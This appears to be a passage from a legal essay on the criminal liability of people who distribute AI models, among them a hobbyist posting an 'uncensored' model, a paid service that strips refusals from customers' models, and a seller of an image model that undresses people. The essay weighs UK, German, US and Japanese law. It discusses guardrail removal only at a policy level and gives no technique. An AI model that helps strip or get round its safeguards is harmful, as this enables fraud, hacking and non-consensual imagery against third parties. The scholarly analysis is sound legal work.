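Each download, taken alone, is 97 per cent likely to be harmless. But the chance that at least one leads to misuse is 48.8 per cent for 22 downloads, 50.4 per cent for 23 and about 95 per cent for 100. Some misuse is therefore more likely than not from 23 downloads on.

If the "article" in section 3A is the individual copy, the hobbyist can distribute a million copies without committing the belief offence, even though he would expect 30,000 people to misuse them. If the article is the model, he commits the offence at about the 23rd download, provided he has calculated the probability of misuse and believes the result.

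The second reading would also catch careful sellers. Suppose the same share of the testing firm's applicants, 3 per cent, are criminals, and its checks reject nine in ten of them and no honest applicants. About 0.3 per cent of its clients would then be criminals. At roughly 225 clients, some misuse would become more likely than not, and the firm would become an offender simply because it had grown. This is a good reason to prefer the first reading, which the official notes to the 2006 Act also support.

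The independence assumption also affects the result. Suppose everyone finds the model through the same link, and there is a 3 per cent chance that the link is on a crime forum where every reader means harm. The chance of any misuse is 3 per cent whether 23 people follow the link or 23,000 do. A real seller would not know which assumption is closer to the truth, and the prosecution must prove what he believed.

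Japan's Supreme Court avoided this problem in the Winny case by looking at the proportion of users who break the law, which does not rise as a product becomes popular. Under that test, three per cent would surely count as exceptional. A rule about proportions seems fairer to the hobbyist than either reading of "likely", though it gives no weight to the 30,000 people who misuse a very popular model.

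Encouraging or assisting crime may be a better charge for English prosecutors, since it is enough for a person to believe that their act will help with at least one offence. Posting a model is a single act, and if each of 1,000 downloads has a 3 per cent chance of being misused, the chance that none is misused is less than one in a trillion. But the same reasoning would apply to the company that released the original model and to the developers of Nmap. Publishers would have to rely on the defence of acting reasonably, and a jury would have to decide whether releasing open software is reasonable.

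The other tests favour the hobbyist more clearly. The German test requires a program to have a criminal purpose, and "uncensored" is not a clear sign of one, because novelists and security researchers want such models too. He would be in much more trouble if he had trained the model on working malware. The American test favours him because he has no contact with anyone who downloads the model.

The outcome for the hobbyist is most uncertain under *Grokster*. The distributors in that case had only failed to build filters, while he deliberately removed some. That is stronger evidence of his intent, but there is little other evidence, since he earns nothing from infringers or criminals and does not address them.

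### The removal service

The owner of the removal service knows very little about his customers because he chose not to find out, and that choice seems to help him more than it should.

This seller changes the customer's model so that it stops refusing requests. He doesn't intend anybody to commit a computer crime with it, so the change does not give the model a criminal purpose under section 202c. Conditional intent may be enough to convict someone who supplies a program that already has such a purpose, but it cannot give a program that purpose. He is at greater risk under German accomplice law, where conditional intent is enough, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues would place most of the liability on the last person to modify a model. But a prosecutor would first have to show that a customer had committed a crime.

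In Britain, the result may depend on whose computer he uses. Under the text in *Computer misuse offences*, the belief offence covers supplying or offering to supply an article, but not adapting one. If he takes a copy of the customer's model and sends back an altered one, he has arguably supplied an article. If he logs in to the customer's machine and alters the model there, he has adapted an article and perhaps supplied nothing. The distinction makes little sense as policy, because the work and the customer are the same in both cases.

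A prosecutor would also have to prove the owner's belief, and the Crown Prosecution Service accepts that mere suspicion is not enough. If 3 per cent of customers are criminals, a remark makes a customer more likely than not to be one only if criminals make it more than 32.3 times as often as honest customers do (97 divided by 3). The question "Will it write ransomware that gets past antivirus?" might well meet that threshold, but an owner who never talks to his customers never hears it.

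Ochoa quotes the American definition of willful blindness from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning it. Telling customers "do not tell us your plans" is probably such an action, as is deleting a message in which a customer began to explain them, but merely failing to ask is probably not. The owner must also think it highly probable that this particular customer is a criminal, which a general rate of 3 per cent does not show. Even full knowledge would not be enough for aiding and abetting, which requires him to want the crime to succeed.

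Mexico also complained that gun makers had not designed serial numbers that criminals could not remove. The U.S. Supreme Court said the law did not require such a design and that leaving it out did not make the makers accomplices. A developer whose guardrails come off easily is in much the same position. The removal service is more like a workshop that files the numbers off other people's guns. Congress has made it a crime to ship a gun across state lines with its serial number removed, but there is no such rule for guardrails. The comparison is a little unfair to the service's owner, since people have many more honest reasons to want a model without refusals than a gun without a number.

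The seller's advertisement could decide the matter. An advertisement on a site for developers that says "Run your own model without refusals" promotes nothing illegal. But if the seller wrote "No questions asked" on a forum where people trade stolen bank logins, readers would understand that he was offering the model for crime.

### The image seller

Hacking tool laws do not apply to the image seller because undressing someone in a picture is not a computer crime. In England he faces section 66I. A jury would decide what the model is for by looking at all the circumstances, such as its name, the sample pictures and whether a buyer can start from a photograph of a real person. The seller's own view would not settle the question. If the model only invents people from a written description, "artists and photographers" is a believable market, but a sample showing the same woman dressed and undressed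 would make it much less believable.

A seller does not necessarily sell a model for misuse just because some buyers misuse it. But suppose a victim writes to the seller, names the buyer and sends the picture the buyer made with the model. If the seller keeps selling the model unchanged, a reasonable person has stronger grounds to think that such buyers are part of the intended market.

He would then have to prove that he took all reasonable steps to prevent images without consent. He may find it hardest to explain why he sold a file instead of running the model on a website, where he could have checked each photograph, refused pictures of other people and closed the accounts of buyers who broke the rules. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise providers to prefer hosted models for much the same reason. If juries agreed that he should have hosted the model, selling a downloadable image model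 of this kind would be close to unlawful in itself. He could reply that artists have good reasons not to send unpublished work to a stranger's server, and that juries should take this into account when deciding what is reasonable.

American law is more lenient towards the image seller, as long as he advertises carefully. It has long focused on advertising. Ochoa describes a 1911 case in which the Supreme Court held a film company liable for cinemas' unauthorised showings of *Ben Hur*, because it had "not only expected but invoked by advertisement" that use. The image seller's before-and-after picture would invoke his buyers' use in the same way. Aiding and abetting also requires that a buyer has committed a crime, and a buyer who keeps the picture to himself has not committed one where the law punishes only sharing a fake nude.

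German prosecutors would be most interested if a buyer made abuse images of children, and moving abroad may not protect the seller. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that German law treats a seller who helps a buyer commit a crime as offending both where the seller acts and where the buyer acts. It also lets prosecutors pursue crimes involving abuse images even if everyone involved is foreign and everything happened outside Germany.

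### What the offences leave out

The British belief offence covers only articles for three groups of computer offences: unauthorised access, impairing a computer, and causing or risking serious damage. A chatbot that writes scam emails falls under the Fraud Act instead, and a model that helps someone make a poison falls under neither. German law is similarly divided. *Stellungnahme Stuckenberg*, a law professor's 2007 advice to the German parliament on section 202c, mentions another offence with the same structure for programs used in computer fraud. The removal service removes refusals about hacking, fraud, drugs and weapons all at once, so a law about one kind of crime covers only part of what its customers get.

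A general model's purpose is also hard to identify. Stuckenberg warned that people can use even harmless everyday programs for computer crimes, so a program's suitability for crime must not be enough to bring it under a hacking tool law. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reports that British commentators made the same point about web browsers, which can open a badly protected machine without any special software. A general model is similar, but it can do far more for a criminal. A court will either find that it has no particular purpose or have to rely on how the seller changed and advertised it.

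Timing also makes it difficult to treat the owner as an accomplice. A customer might pay the removal service in March out of curiosity and first think of a crime in October. In March there would be no planned crime for the owner to know about or want to help. His belief about likely future use could still make him guilty, but an accomplice needs a much closer connection to what the customer later did.

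When the hobbyist gives his model away, there may also be no record of how people use it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers AI agents that hire people to carry out parts of a crime, and notes that an open model may not require a user account. Investigators may then be unable to identify the user or find the instructions he typed, and without those they cannot tell whether the agent did what he wanted or went beyond it. Without records, the hobbyist also cannot show that most people used his model honestly.

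### Evidence for and against the seller

A disclaimer is of little use unless the seller acts on it. The testing firm can list forbidden uses in a contract and cancel the contract if a client breaks it, but the hobbyist has no client contracts to cancel. If the removal service adds a checkbox reading "I will not use this for crime", honest and dishonest customers can tick it equally easily, so the owner learns nothing from it.

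Customer checks are better evidence because they cost money and turn some people away. They also give the seller knowledge about its clients. A firm that asks every client for proof of ownership will eventually get a suspicious answer, and selling to that client anyway is worse than selling to one it never checked. A seller therefore benefits from checks only if it is willing to lose sales because of them.

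Some safety features are weaker evidence about a seller than they appear. Many hacking agents ask a human operator to approve each step. Happe and colleagues point out that this protects honest users from accidents but does not stop criminals, who can approve an attack on someone else's network. The testing firm would do better to show a court that its model refuses to attack any target outside the client's verified list.

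Usage logs can help either side. The forum seller's logs record what his customers asked for and what he gave them. The testing firm's logs may show that an attack came from one dishonest employee at a client. According to the German study, a provider who unknowingly stores users' illegal images is not criminally liable, but he must remove them without delay once he learns of them. If he sells logs that he knows contain child abuse images, he may be guilty of distributing the images.

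A court has little reason to hold it against a seller that he keeps no logs if he promised privacy from the beginning. But if he switched the logs off the day after a complaint, it looks like he did so to avoid learning the truth.

A seller's response to a warning may be the best evidence of his attitude, but countries give it very different weight. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think that if a provider decides not to remove illegal material because of the cost, a German court could treat that decision as evidence against the provider. In Britain, section 66K protects a host that unknowingly stores a user's fake-nude generator and promptly removes it once it learns what it is.

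American copyright law used to be similar. A 2007 appeals court ruling quoted by Ochoa held that an operator was liable if it knew of specific infringing material and could take "simple measures" against it but did not. *Cox* appears to have ended that rule. Outside copyright, the U.S. Supreme Court called the gun makers' failure to police their dealers a mere omission, and omissions rarely make anyone an accomplice.

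The hobbyist can respond to a warning only by deleting his page. Copies that people have already downloaded will remain, but deleting the page still shows that he does not accept the misuse. If he instead posts an improved version, as Isamu Kaneko did with Winny, a court might not give him the benefit of the doubt that Kaneko received.

The European Union's AI Act requires some providers to assess and monitor the risks of their models. A careful provider's assessment will list the crimes that users might commit, and it can later help to prove that the provider foresaw them. Courts should look at what the provider did about each risk, because otherwise providers would be legally safer if they wrote shorter reports.

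### What scholars propose

The proposal for new law most relevant to model sellers is an offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's guardrails, which Krook suggests for users. Krook notes that it could burden people who bypass guardrails for research, but would also extend to users the safety standards that governments set for developers.

It is hard to draft an offence that covers the owner of the removal service but not a researcher who tests her own copy of a model. If the offence requires only an intent to bypass the guardrails, the owner is guilty every time he does his job, and so is the researcher. If it also requires an intent to cause harm, it covers criminal customers but usually misses the owner, who wants only the $200. To convict him and spare the researcher, a legislature would have to add something about his customers, such as a belief that the customer was probably a criminal,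 and he could avoid that too by asking nothing. Requiring paid removal services to identify their customers would deal with him more directly, though it would not affect the hobbyist.

Krook would also make developers strictly liable, meaning guilty without proof of intent or carelessness, when their agents cause risks to society as a whole. He compares them with chemical manufacturers whose products leak into a river. For other harms, he suggests inferring a company's state of mind from its systems and practices, as Australian courts have done. He would let a developer blame the harm on a user who bypassed its guardrails only if the bypass was sophisticated, since a company should not benefit from guardrails that anyone can remove.

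Happe and colleagues start from the ethics of security research and argue that a maker should not release a tool that helps attackers significantly more than defenders, although this conflicts with the hacker tradition of publishing everything. They also describe review boards, like those for dangerous biological research, that would assess a new security model before publication. Such a review would help with a model that can sabotage a power grid on its own, but the hobbyist has no institution and would probably never go before a board. It is also hard to measure in advance whether a tool will help attackers or defenders more.

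Albrecht's proposed offence drops the purpose test, so it would treat the hobbyist and the removal service more harshly than section 202c does. Volokh's rule for speech that helps criminals would usually protect the hobbyist.

Open-model developers' strongest objection to these duties is that they cannot fulfil them. A company that hosts its model can update the guardrails every week, but a developer who publishes a model cannot change the copies other people have downloaded. A continuing duty to keep downloaded models safe would therefore amount to a ban on publishing them, and defenders would lose tools like the one Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge part of this objection, warning that the present law might unintentionally criminalise researchers who share model weights and impose expensive moderation on start-ups that only fine-tune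 somebody else's model.

A strong objection from advocates of stricter duties is that rules about purpose and intent will almost never apply to the developer of a general model, however many people the model harms. Baroness Kidron's defeated amendment, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, would have avoided this problem for abuse images, because it applied whatever a service was for. The German study notes that current law contains no explicit duty to prevent such images. Prosecutors have to infer one from the law on accomplices, so providers learn what they should have done only after they are charged.

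The two sides disagree less about what a developer should do before release. The German study recommends cleaning the training data more strictly, releasing models in stages so that others can test them, and asking archives to adopt rules for removing dangerous files. Developers can do the first two without controlling anyone's copy afterwards. Cleaning the data also works better than guardrails against a removal service, which can suppress a model's refusals but cannot restore knowledge the model never learned. Someone would have to train the model on the missing material, as the image seller did with his nude photographs, and that would give a prosecutor much better evidence of what that person wanted the model to do.
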